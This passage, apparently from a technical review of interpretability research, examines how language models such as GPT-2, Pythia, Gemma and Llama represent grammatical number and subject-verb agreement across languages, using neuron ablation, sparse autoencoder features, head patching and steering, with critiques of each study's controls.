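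For each set, they recorded every unit's absolute activation at the last token of each sentence. They used a t-test to compare these values between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, then selected the 1% of units with the highest scores (768 units in GPT-2 XL). When they did this separately on two halves of a set, the selected units overlapped by 63% to 95%, depending on the set. When they randomly labeled grammatical sentences "grammatical" or "ungrammatical", the overlap was about 1%, as expected by chance.

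They then selected units using half of the pairs, set those units to zero, and measured accuracy on the other half. They also repeated the test with other numbers of units, and with an average activation in place of zero. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, over all 67 sets and seven models:

| Units changed | Selected units | Random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
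| 0.5%, set to zero | 5.3 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| 1%, set to zero | 7.6 | 1.7 | 5.9 |
| 5%, set to zero | 15.2 | 12.7 | 2.5 |
| 1%, set to the average | 7.9 | 5.8 | 2.1 |

The selected units always mattered more than random ones, but the difference was small in the last two rows. The average is also a crude replacement, because it is computed over all units and layers instead of separately for each unit. Results varied widely by model. Setting 1% of units to zero lowered accuracy by 20.9 points in Gemma-3-4B but only 0.8 in DeepSeek's model.

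The different kinds of agreement shared some units. The units for one set of subject-verb pairs overlapped by 40% on average with those for another. The overlap was 23% with sets for other kinds of agreement, such as "these authors", and 7% with sets unrelated to agreement. No unit in any model was among the top 1% for all 67 sets, so the study found no general-purpose grammar units.

One of the paper's controls weakens the 23% result. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but not the grammar. The units that responded to this change overlapped by 13% with the agreement units, more than the units for non-agreement grammar did. Some of the sharing may therefore reflect a general response to an unexpected word.

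As with any grammaticality pair, the activations differ only once the model has processed the verb, so the units may detect the error without having helped the model choose the verb. Kryvosheieva and colleagues say that testing the causal role of the shared units will require further interventions. One such test would set the units for "these authors" to zero and measure accuracy on "the authors are".

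They compared languages in the same way, using Gemma-3-4B. Units for Russian agreement overlapped by 10% with those for English agreement, about twice their overlap with units for other English phenomena. The overlap for Chinese was 2%. Only Chinese agreement between nouns and classifiers (words placed between a number and a noun) overlapped more with English agreement than with the rest of English grammar. Chinese pronoun agreement was at chance.

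For subject-verb number agreement, Kryvosheieva and colleagues used MultiBLiMP's pairs in 90 languages. The overlap between the units selected for two languages ranged from 72% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech to none for Tamil and Breton. Among the 57 languages with complete grammatical descriptions, more similar languages shared more units, with a rank correlation of 0.46. Dataset size could account for part of this, because some of the 90 languages have only about ten pairs, and units selected from so few are unreliable. In an English set of 40 pairs, the units selected from the two halves overlapped less with each other than the units from the whole set did with those from BLiMP. If closely related languages also tend to have larger datasets, their overlap will look higher for that reason alone.

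### Tracing number through sparse autoencoder features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate these by describing each activation as a sum of a few features from a list of thousands. Marks and colleagues traced agreement through such features in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Solinsky and Pakhomov reused three of that paper's sets of counterfactual pairs: subjects followed by a prepositional phrase ("The man in the park"), subjects followed by a relative clause ("The man that the dog sees"), and subjects inside a relative clause ("The man that the dog"). They added a fourth set of their own, with longer clauses.

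Their first test asks whether a feature's values separate singular from plural openings. It uses Cliff's delta, which compares every plural value with every singular value:

δ = share of comparisons in which the plural value is higher − share in which it is lower.

For example, if a feature has the values 3, 4 and 5 on plural openings and 0, 1 and 4 on singular ones, the plural value is higher in seven of the nine comparisons, lower in one and equal in one. This gives δ = (7 − 1)/9 = 0.67. Solinsky and Pakhomov required a value above 0.7 or below −0.7, so this feature would narrowly miss the cutoff.

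The second test gives the plural opening the feature's value from the singular opening, and then does the reverse. The result is a normalised recovery that uses their score over many verbs instead of a single logit difference. The same method can measure the effect of one feature on another. For instance, giving a plural subject the singular value of one feature in the first MLP layer moved a feature that promotes plural verbs at the last word 75% of the way to its singular value.

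By linking features in this way, they found three routes in Pythia-70M:

- When the subject is inside the relative clause and next to its verb, number doesn't have to move between positions.
- When other words intervene, one route goes directly from the subject to the last word.
- A second route for such sentences passes through the word right after the subject, such as "that".

Part of the second of these long-distance routes depends on one feature suppressing another. The first feature is high after singular subjects, and the second promotes plural verbs. A plural subject lowers the first feature, so it suppresses the second less. The second feature is also the one that wrongly promotes a plural verb after "The boys that the mother".

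The division between adjacent and separated subjects matches what the 2021 study found in GPT-2's neurons and what Marks and colleagues found using features. Three methods revealed the same distinction in different models, so it is unlikely to be an accident of any one method.

Solinsky and Pakhomov had less success explaining how the model selects the noun to take number from. For one important attention head, they removed each of 1,024 features from the vector the head uses to find relevant earlier words. For about 11.0% of the features, more than a hundred, removal at least halved the subject's effect on the verb-promoting feature. But the same was true for 11.6% of random vectors, so they could not conclude that the features were important and abandoned this part of the analysis.

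### A feature that works only when forced

Feature 4:mlp:961, from an MLP layer of Pythia-70M, was the earlier example of why testing only one construction can mislead. When Solinsky and Pakhomov set it to a high value at the last word of openings such as "The man that the dog sees", it consistently makes plural verbs more likely. In ordinary runs, however, its value depends on whether "dog" is singular or plural, not "man".

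The next verb in these sentences has to agree with the main subject, so the feature can't be what makes the model use a plural verb after "The men that the dog sees". Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the model doesn't use the feature at all for agreement in this construction. The feature may belong to the mechanism for verbs inside the clause, since they found features in the same MLP layer that were specific to those sentences.

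A candidate feature therefore has to pass two checks in the construction under study:

- In ordinary runs, its values at the position in question separate sentences with singular subjects from those with plural ones.
- Changing it from the value it has in one half of a pair to the value it has in the other changes the verb.

The first check alone isn't enough either, because Pythia-70M has more features that mark plural nouns than features that affect the verb.

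With counterfactual pairs, the second check includes part of the first. "The man that the dog sees" and "The men that the dog sees" have the same noun inside the clause, so 4:mlp:961 should have nearly the same value in both, and swapping that value between them should change almost nothing. The misleading result came from choosing a high value by hand instead of taking it from the other sentence.

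### Is plural marked and singular the default?

Linguists call a grammatical value marked when a language adds something to signal it, as English adds "-s" to signal the plural in "authors". Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that language models mark only plural nouns, partly because all but one of the embedding features that affected the verb in the three models were high for plural nouns and low for singular ones. The exception, a feature in Llama, mattered only for subjects inside a relative clause.

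They also found that removing a plural feature usually had a larger effect than adding one. The table gives recoveries for the strongest embedding feature in each model:

| Model | Change | Before a relative clause | Before a prepositional phrase | Inside a relative clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | plural to singular | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| | singular to plural | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
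| Gemma-2-2B | plural to singular | 0.56 | 0.47 | 1.10 |
| | singular to plural | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | plural to singular | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| | singular to plural | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.96 |

Plural features predominate in all three models, but the difference between removing and adding them does not appear in all three. In Llama, adding the main plural feature has a larger effect than removing it in every construction.

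Where removing a feature has a larger effect than adding one, the reason may be that the verb preference responds more steeply near the plural end, not that singular is the default. Suppose eight plural features each contribute 1 to a total, x, and the preference moves (x/8)² of the way from singular to plural. Removing one feature from a plural subject lowers x from 8 to 7 and reduces the effect by 23%. Adding one to a singular subject raises x from 0 to 1 and produces less than 2% of the effect. With the same steeper response near the plural end, this would also happen if x ran from −4 to +4, with singular and plural as equal opposites. Pythia-70M's figures fit this pattern. Before a relative clause, the recoveries of its eight listed features add up to 3.6 for removing and 0.8 for adding.

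The count of features may have another explanation too. A sparse autoencoder is trained to describe each activation with few features, whose values are normally zero or positive. If a model gives singular nouns the value −1 on some coordinate, plural nouns +1 and other words 0, the autoencoder can learn a "noun" feature that contributes −1 and a "plural" feature that adds 2. These two features reproduce every value exactly, and a singular noun uses only one feature, where it would use two if the autoencoder had separate "noun", "singular" and "plural" features. The researcher would then find a plural feature and no singular one, although the model treats singular and plural symmetrically.

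Other parts of Pythia-70M have features that are high for singular. One is involved in the double negative described above, and singular features also appeared on the nouns themselves in the set with longer clauses. "Singular is the absence of a plural mark" therefore describes at most how the model first represents nouns, not how it carries number all the way to the verb.

Results from GPT-2 offer some independent support for the idea that plural nouns send a signal and singular nouns do not. When the 2021 study tested verbs inside a relative clause, a plural noun before the clause made the correct verb much less certain after singular subjects and much more certain after plural ones. A singular noun in the same place had little effect in either case.

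The same study found that GPT-2 Medium preferred the correct verb by a wider margin after plural subjects than after singular ones, in every construction. The study suggests that plural verbs are the default, since English adds the "-s" to singular verbs. But in Pythia-70M, Solinsky and Pakhomov found that the default favours singular verbs, and that plural subjects work mainly by suppressing that default. The two models may differ, or GPT-2's margin may reflect how common plural verb forms are in text. Either way, claims about a default for nouns and a default for verbs need separate tests.

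Besides setting the number coordinate to zero, a researcher could test whether the model treats singular as the default for nouns by using openings such as "The sheep", where nothing shows the number. If singular is the default, the activations for these openings should resemble those for singular subjects. If singular and plural are equal opposites, the activations should fall between those for singular and plural subjects. The researcher would need to check several such nouns, because a model may have learned from its training text that a particular one is usually plural.

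## Testing whether languages share one representation

A researcher can trace number through a model in English and again in Spanish without learning whether the model represents it the same way in both. Three kinds of evidence bear on that question, from weakest to strongest:

- The same components, such as attention heads, matter for agreement in both languages.
- A probe or feature found in one language also separates singular from plural in the other.
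- A direction found in one language changes the verb in the other.

Two languages can use the same component to encode number but represent it along different directions. Suppose an attention head writes two coordinates at the last word. After English subjects it writes (1, 0) for plural and (−1, 0) for singular, and after Spanish subjects it writes (0, 1) and (0, −1). Patching this head changes the verb in both languages, but adding the English direction to a Spanish sentence doesn't change the coordinate that Spanish verbs depend on.

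Suppose the head writes (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, −1) after Spanish subjects, while Spanish verbs still depend only on the second coordinate. A probe that learned to read the first coordinate in English would classify every Spanish subject correctly, but changing that coordinate would not affect the Spanish verb.

### Neurons in small multilingual models

Mueller and colleagues translated the 2021 study's sentences into French, German, Dutch and Finnish and patched single neurons in two multilingual models, XGLM (a left-to-right model with 564 million parameters) and a multilingual version of BERT. For each language and construction, they took the 30 neurons with the largest effects and counted how many of these neurons two languages shared.

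The overlap in agreement neurons between languages was significantly above chance for every construction in XGLM, but not for most constructions in multilingual BERT. In both models, two constructions in the same language shared far more neurons than two languages did, and Mueller and colleagues concluded that most agreement neurons are specific to one language.

A statistically significant overlap can still be small. XGLM has 25,600 neurons, so two random sets of 30 share 30 × 30 / 25,600 ≈ 0.035 neurons on average, and the chance that they share two or more is about 6 in 10,000. An overlap of two neurons would be significant, even though the other 28 in each set would differ.

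However, comparing only the strongest neurons can miss real sharing. A direction usually spreads over many neurons, so two languages could use nearly the same direction and still have different neurons in their top 30.

### Similar heads across agreeing languages

Gidi and colleagues studied attention heads in six models from five families, with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They patched each head in their conjugation prompts and recorded the effect, which gave a layer-by-head grid of effects for each language. They then took the absolute values of the effects and correlated the grids of two languages in the same model.

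They used two measures of a head's effect. Minimal-pair recovery is the normalised recovery of the logit difference between the two verb forms, so it works only where the verb changes form. Target-logit recovery is the average rise in the logit of the correct form, which they could compute for all 29 languages.

With minimal-pair recovery, the average correlation among the 24 agreeing languages was 0.59. For "he" and "they", the only contrast that changes number alone, it was 0.54 when the plural run was the source and 0.56 when the singular run was. The correlations for "I" and "you" were higher, at 0.69 and 0.63. The standard deviations were around 0.3, so some pairs of languages were much more alike than others.

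Target-logit recovery gave lower and more variable correlations among the same languages. Gidi and colleagues infer that models share the mechanism for choosing between verb endings across languages more than the mechanism for predicting the verb in general. On this measure, languages with subject-verb agreement resembled each other much more than they resembled Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Chinese in every model family.

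English fell in between. Its verb stays the same when "I" becomes "you" but changes when "I" becomes "he". In all six models, the English grids were closer to those of the agreeing languages where the verb changes.

Because these correlations ignore sign, a head that promotes the correct form in Spanish and suppresses it in Finnish counts as a match. The correlations therefore show that important heads are in similar places, but not that those heads have the same effect.

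Gidi and colleagues measured where the 20 most important attention heads direct their attention when the model predicts the ending. In the agreeing languages, 29% of the attention went to the pronoun, whichever measure had selected the heads, compared with 18% in the non-agreeing languages. When a head was in the top 20 for two agreeing languages, its attention profiles in those languages had an average similarity of 0.93.

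The 0.93 correlation is less impressive than it looks, because a profile has only three shares (the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else), and "everything else" is the largest in every group. The average profiles are about (0.29, 0.02, 0.69) for agreeing languages and (0.18, 0.06, 0.76) for non-agreeing ones. Gidi and colleagues present these two profiles as clearly different, yet their correlation is 0.97. Averages are smoother than individual heads, so the two correlations aren't strictly comparable, but the 0.93 still needs a baseline from heads unrelated to agreement.

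### How much the common frame could explain

Every prompt follows the same frame, so a head that responds to conjugation tables or always attends to the previous word could matter in all the languages without contributing to ordinary agreement.

The non-agreeing languages control for this, because their prompts have the same frame and the same change of pronoun. Swedish resembles Spanish less than Italian does, so the frame can't fully explain the similarity.

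But the control has a weakness. The Swedish verb is the same after "han" (he) and "de" (they), so patching may change its logit very little, and the grid may be mostly noise. Noise lowers a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two grids. A grid's reliability is the correlation we would get by computing it twice, from separate prompts in the same language. Suppose the true correlation is 0.65 for every pair of languages, and the reliability is 0.9 for agreeing languages and 0.3 for the others. The observed correlations would then be 0.59 between two agreeing languages, 0.34 between an agreeing and a non-agreeing one, and 0.20 between two non-agreeing ones. Agreeing languages would stand out even though they were no more alike than the rest.

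Gidi and colleagues report relatively low similarity among the non-agreeing languages, even though three of the four are Scandinavian and have almost identical prompts, so noise may be lowering the scores. Splitting each language's 50 prompts in half and correlating the two resulting grids would show how reliable the grids are. Noise could also contribute to the English result, although comparing English with itself keeps the language and tokenizer the same.

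Another useful baseline is a different task in the same language. *The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used one in a study of the 560-million-parameter BLOOM. In the main task, the model completed sentences such as "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The researchers recorded how often each attention head contributed strongly. The correlation between English and Chinese on this task was 0.72, while the correlation between this task and one about past-tense verbs, both in English, was 0.48. So head activity can be fairly similar even across unrelated tasks. Gidi and colleagues' correlations come from a different measure, but they would be easier to interpret alongside a similar baseline, such as a contrast between present and past tense in the same frame.

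Zhang and colleagues also found similar circuits for the "Susan and Mary" task in GPT-2 and in a separate model trained only on Chinese. The same task can therefore lead to similar mechanisms in two languages without one model reusing the same circuit for both.

### Features that several languages share

Brinkmann and colleagues looked for features shared across languages in Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, which was trained for 23 languages. For each language and grammatical property, they trained a probe on the residual stream at layer 16, midway through the model. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer, then used a form of attribution patching to find the 32 features that most affected each probe.

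For the same property, the sets of 32 features from different languages overlapped by up to half, measured as the shared features divided by all the features in either set. An overlap of half means about 21 shared features, since 21 / (64 − 21) = 0.49. The overlap was larger for properties that many languages mark, such as number. It was about the same in both models, so a model doesn't seem to need balanced training data to develop shared features.

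Removing features led to a similar conclusion. Brinkmann and colleagues called a feature multilingual if it was in the top 32 for at least two languages. Removing all multilingual features lowered the average accuracy of the Llama probes to 61%, and removing only the most widely shared quarter of them lowered it to 64%. These averages cover gender, tense and other properties as well as number. The probes therefore relied mostly on a small group of widely shared features.

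The probes' input is a problem for testing agreement because it was the sum of the activations at every word. A feature for plural nouns anywhere in the sentence would therefore affect the probes, even if the subject was singular. Brinkmann and colleagues did find features that they describe as indicating the presence of plural nouns.

The autoencoder may also exaggerate the sharing, because it was trained mostly on English text and had little opportunity to learn features used only in other languages, such as Chinese. Brinkmann and colleagues checked how well Llama predicts text when the autoencoder's reconstructions replace its activations. On a scale where 1 means no loss, the score was 0.93 for English but 0.81 for Chinese.

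Training a probe in each language and comparing features is an indirect test of transfer. A more direct test would train a number probe only on English subjects and score it on Spanish or Finnish ones.

### Changing number during translation

Brinkmann and colleagues then tested whether the shared features affect what a model writes. They had the model translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they held a single feature at a multiple of the highest value it normally reaches. They counted an attempt as successful if the intervention changed the label that the probe for the targeted property gave the translation. Intervening on one feature was often enough, though not for every property, and it rarely changed the labels from the probes for other properties.

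The probes used to measure success had also helped select the features. The test is only partly circular, because the probes were run on the finished translations in new runs without any intervention, so the text itself must have changed. But a probe's label could change even if no verb had switched from singular to plural. Brinkmann and colleagues report that extreme feature values often make a model repeat one word indefinitely, and this might also change the label. Checking the verbs with a parser, or by hand, would be a better test. The paper prints examples in which the change is visible, but these are a selection.

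A second concern is that steering typically required feature values beyond any in the training data, and that Brinkmann and colleagues had to tune these values for each property and language. A feature that did the same job in every language should need roughly the same value in each. They also noticed that some features with a strong effect on a probe had no comparable effect on the model's output, so a feature's effect on a probe doesn't show that the model uses that feature for number.

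### An English direction that changes Spanish verbs

Ferrando and Costa-jussà's study of Gemma 2B provides the strongest kind of evidence. They first traced number through English sentences with subject relative clauses. The information reached the last word mainly through attention head L13H7, in layer 13, and MLPs from that layer onwards turned it into a preference for a singular or plural verb. The same head had the largest effect in Spanish.

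L13H7 attends broadly to the sentence, not just to the subject. Patching showed that information about the subject had reached "that" and the embedded verb by the middle layers, so the head may collect some of it from those words. Solinsky and Pakhomov reported a similar route in Pythia-70M, through the word after the subject.

In layer 13's MLP, a single neuron, number 2069, contributed most to the verb preference. Gemma's neurons multiply two quantities:

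neuron value = g(x·w_gate) × (x·w_in),

where x is the MLP's input and g is a function that stays close to zero when its input is strongly negative. The first factor controls how strongly the neuron responds, and the second can be positive or negative. For neuron 2069, the head's output makes the second factor positive after plural subjects and negative after singular ones. A positive value promotes words like "are" and "were", and a negative one promotes "is", "has" and "was". The Spanish forms of "be" and "have" follow the same pattern. The neuron isn't perfectly tidy, though, because a negative value also promotes a few plural verbs in other languages, such as the Italian "sembrano" (they seem).

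Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a direction for number by applying principal component analysis to the head's outputs on the English sentences. The first component clearly separated singular from plural, presumably because this head's output contains little besides number. The same method had failed on Pythia-1B's whole residual stream, where number accounts for little of the variation.

They then added the English direction to the head's output at the last word of Spanish sentences, or subtracted it:

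new output = old output ± α a,

where a is the direction and α is a strength they chose on separate validation data. Adding it after singular subjects made the model prefer plural verbs, and subtracting it after plural subjects made it prefer singular ones. In one example, the ten most probable next words at first included "era", "es" and "fue" (was, is, was). After the intervention these were gone and "son" and "eran" (are, were) had appeared, while common words such as "de", "se" and "en" were still there.

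Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a similar head in both Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B, and in each the first component separated singular from plural. They report steering results only for Gemma 2 2B, where the English direction reversed the Spanish preference after plural subjects but only weakened it after singular ones. They tested only Gemma models and two languages, and they note that more distant languages might behave differently.

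### How closely the directions match

Ferrando and Costa-jussà tuned α, the multiple of the English direction a that they added, so a changed Spanish verb doesn't prove that the two languages use exactly the same direction. If a and the Spanish direction are unit vectors separated by an angle θ, adding αa moves the Spanish coordinate by α cos θ. At 60 degrees this is half the shift that identical directions would give, and doubling α restores the full shift.

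A swap along the English direction is a stricter test because the source sentence fixes the size of the change. If the sentences in a Spanish pair differ only along the Spanish direction, the swap transfers cos²θ of that difference, where θ is the angle between the two directions. One factor of cos θ arises because only part of the difference lies along the English direction, and the other because only part of the resulting change lies along the Spanish direction. The swap therefore transfers 75% of the difference at 30 degrees, 50% at 45 and 25% at 60. A study could report the effect of swapping along the English direction in Spanish sentences as a share of the effect of swapping along the Spanish direction.

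The paper also doesn't test random directions as a control. A random direction in Gemma 2B's 2,048-dimensional residual stream typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with the Spanish direction, so it would need an α roughly 45 times as large as a perfect match would to have the same effect. An α that large would probably have changed the other likely words too. The result is therefore still good evidence that the two directions overlap substantially.

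### Which English confounds the Spanish test removes

A direction from English pairs might simply promote the words "are" and "were", or reflect how frequent English plurals are and which words usually accompany them. If it also changes "es" to "son", none of these can be the whole explanation. But some confounds exist in both languages:

| Alternative explanation | What English to Spanish shows | A better test |
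|---|---|---|
| The direction promotes particular English verbs | Largely ruled out | Verbs other than "be" and "have" |
| Plural nouns end in "-s" | Not ruled out, because Spanish plurals do too | Italian or Finnish nouns |
| The subject refers to several things | Not ruled out | Nouns whose number differs between the languages |
| The first noun is plural | Not ruled out, because the subject comes first in both | Verbs inside a relative clause |
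| Another word also shows number | Not ruled out, because the Spanish article and embedded verb agree | Past-tense clauses in a language without agreeing articles |

Spanish is a poor choice for testing whether a result depends on the spelling of English plurals, because both languages use the "-s" ending, as in English "executives" and Spanish "ejecutivos". Italian and Finnish avoid this problem with pairs such as Italian "maestro" (teacher) and "maestri", and Finnish "opettaja" (teacher) and "opettajat".

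Translation can also separate grammatical number from meaning, which is hard to do within English. "The people are" corresponds to "la gente es", with a singular noun and verb, and "the furniture is" to "los muebles son", with plural ones. If an English direction tracks grammatical number, it should place "la gente" with the singulars and "los muebles" with the plurals. If it tracks how many things the subject refers to, it should place both with the plurals, so only "la gente" distinguishes the two explanations. None of the studies above reports such a test.

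### Parts that only some languages use

Gemma 2B still processes the two languages somewhat differently. The MLP in layer 17 contributed more to the verb in Spanish than in English. Its neuron 1138 responds only after plural subjects and promotes plural verbs in Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and French. So the model seems to represent number in a shared form and then use some language-specific parts to choose the word.

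Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, found a similar division in Llama 3.2 1B, although they didn't study number. Of about two million features, 540 were each active mainly in one of 15 languages, and most of these were in the middle and late layers. Features shared by at least nine languages were mostly in the early and middle layers. Suppressing one language's features made the model worse at predicting text in that language but had relatively little effect on the others. Andrylie and colleagues considered only features active on more than 10% of the tokens in at least one language, so they would probably have missed something as narrow as a feature for Russian plural verbs.

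The clearest case of a language-specific component concerns tense. Zhang and colleagues gave a small Qwen model sentences like "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", where English needs "walked" but the Chinese verb stays the same. A group of attention heads that copy the verb mattered in both languages, while the last few MLPs mattered only in English. When Zhang and colleagues removed these MLPs, the model's accuracy at choosing the past form over the present one fell from about 97% to 47%, roughly chance. In Chinese, the correct verb was the model's top prediction about 25% of the time before the removal and 24% after.

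Two attention heads in the same model promoted past-tense verbs. One of them was frequently active in the English task but rarely active in the Chinese one. But the heads also promoted Chinese verbs with "le", a suffix that marks a completed action. A component can therefore be active mainly in one language and still represent something that both languages express.

It is also unclear whether the late MLPs are specific to English or to changing a verb's form. The Chinese task only requires the model to repeat a verb, which might not need those MLPs in any language. English verbs such as "cut", which is the same in the present and the past, could settle this. If removing the MLPs made the model fail on "Yesterday I also walked" but not on "Yesterday I also cut", the MLPs would be specific to inflection.
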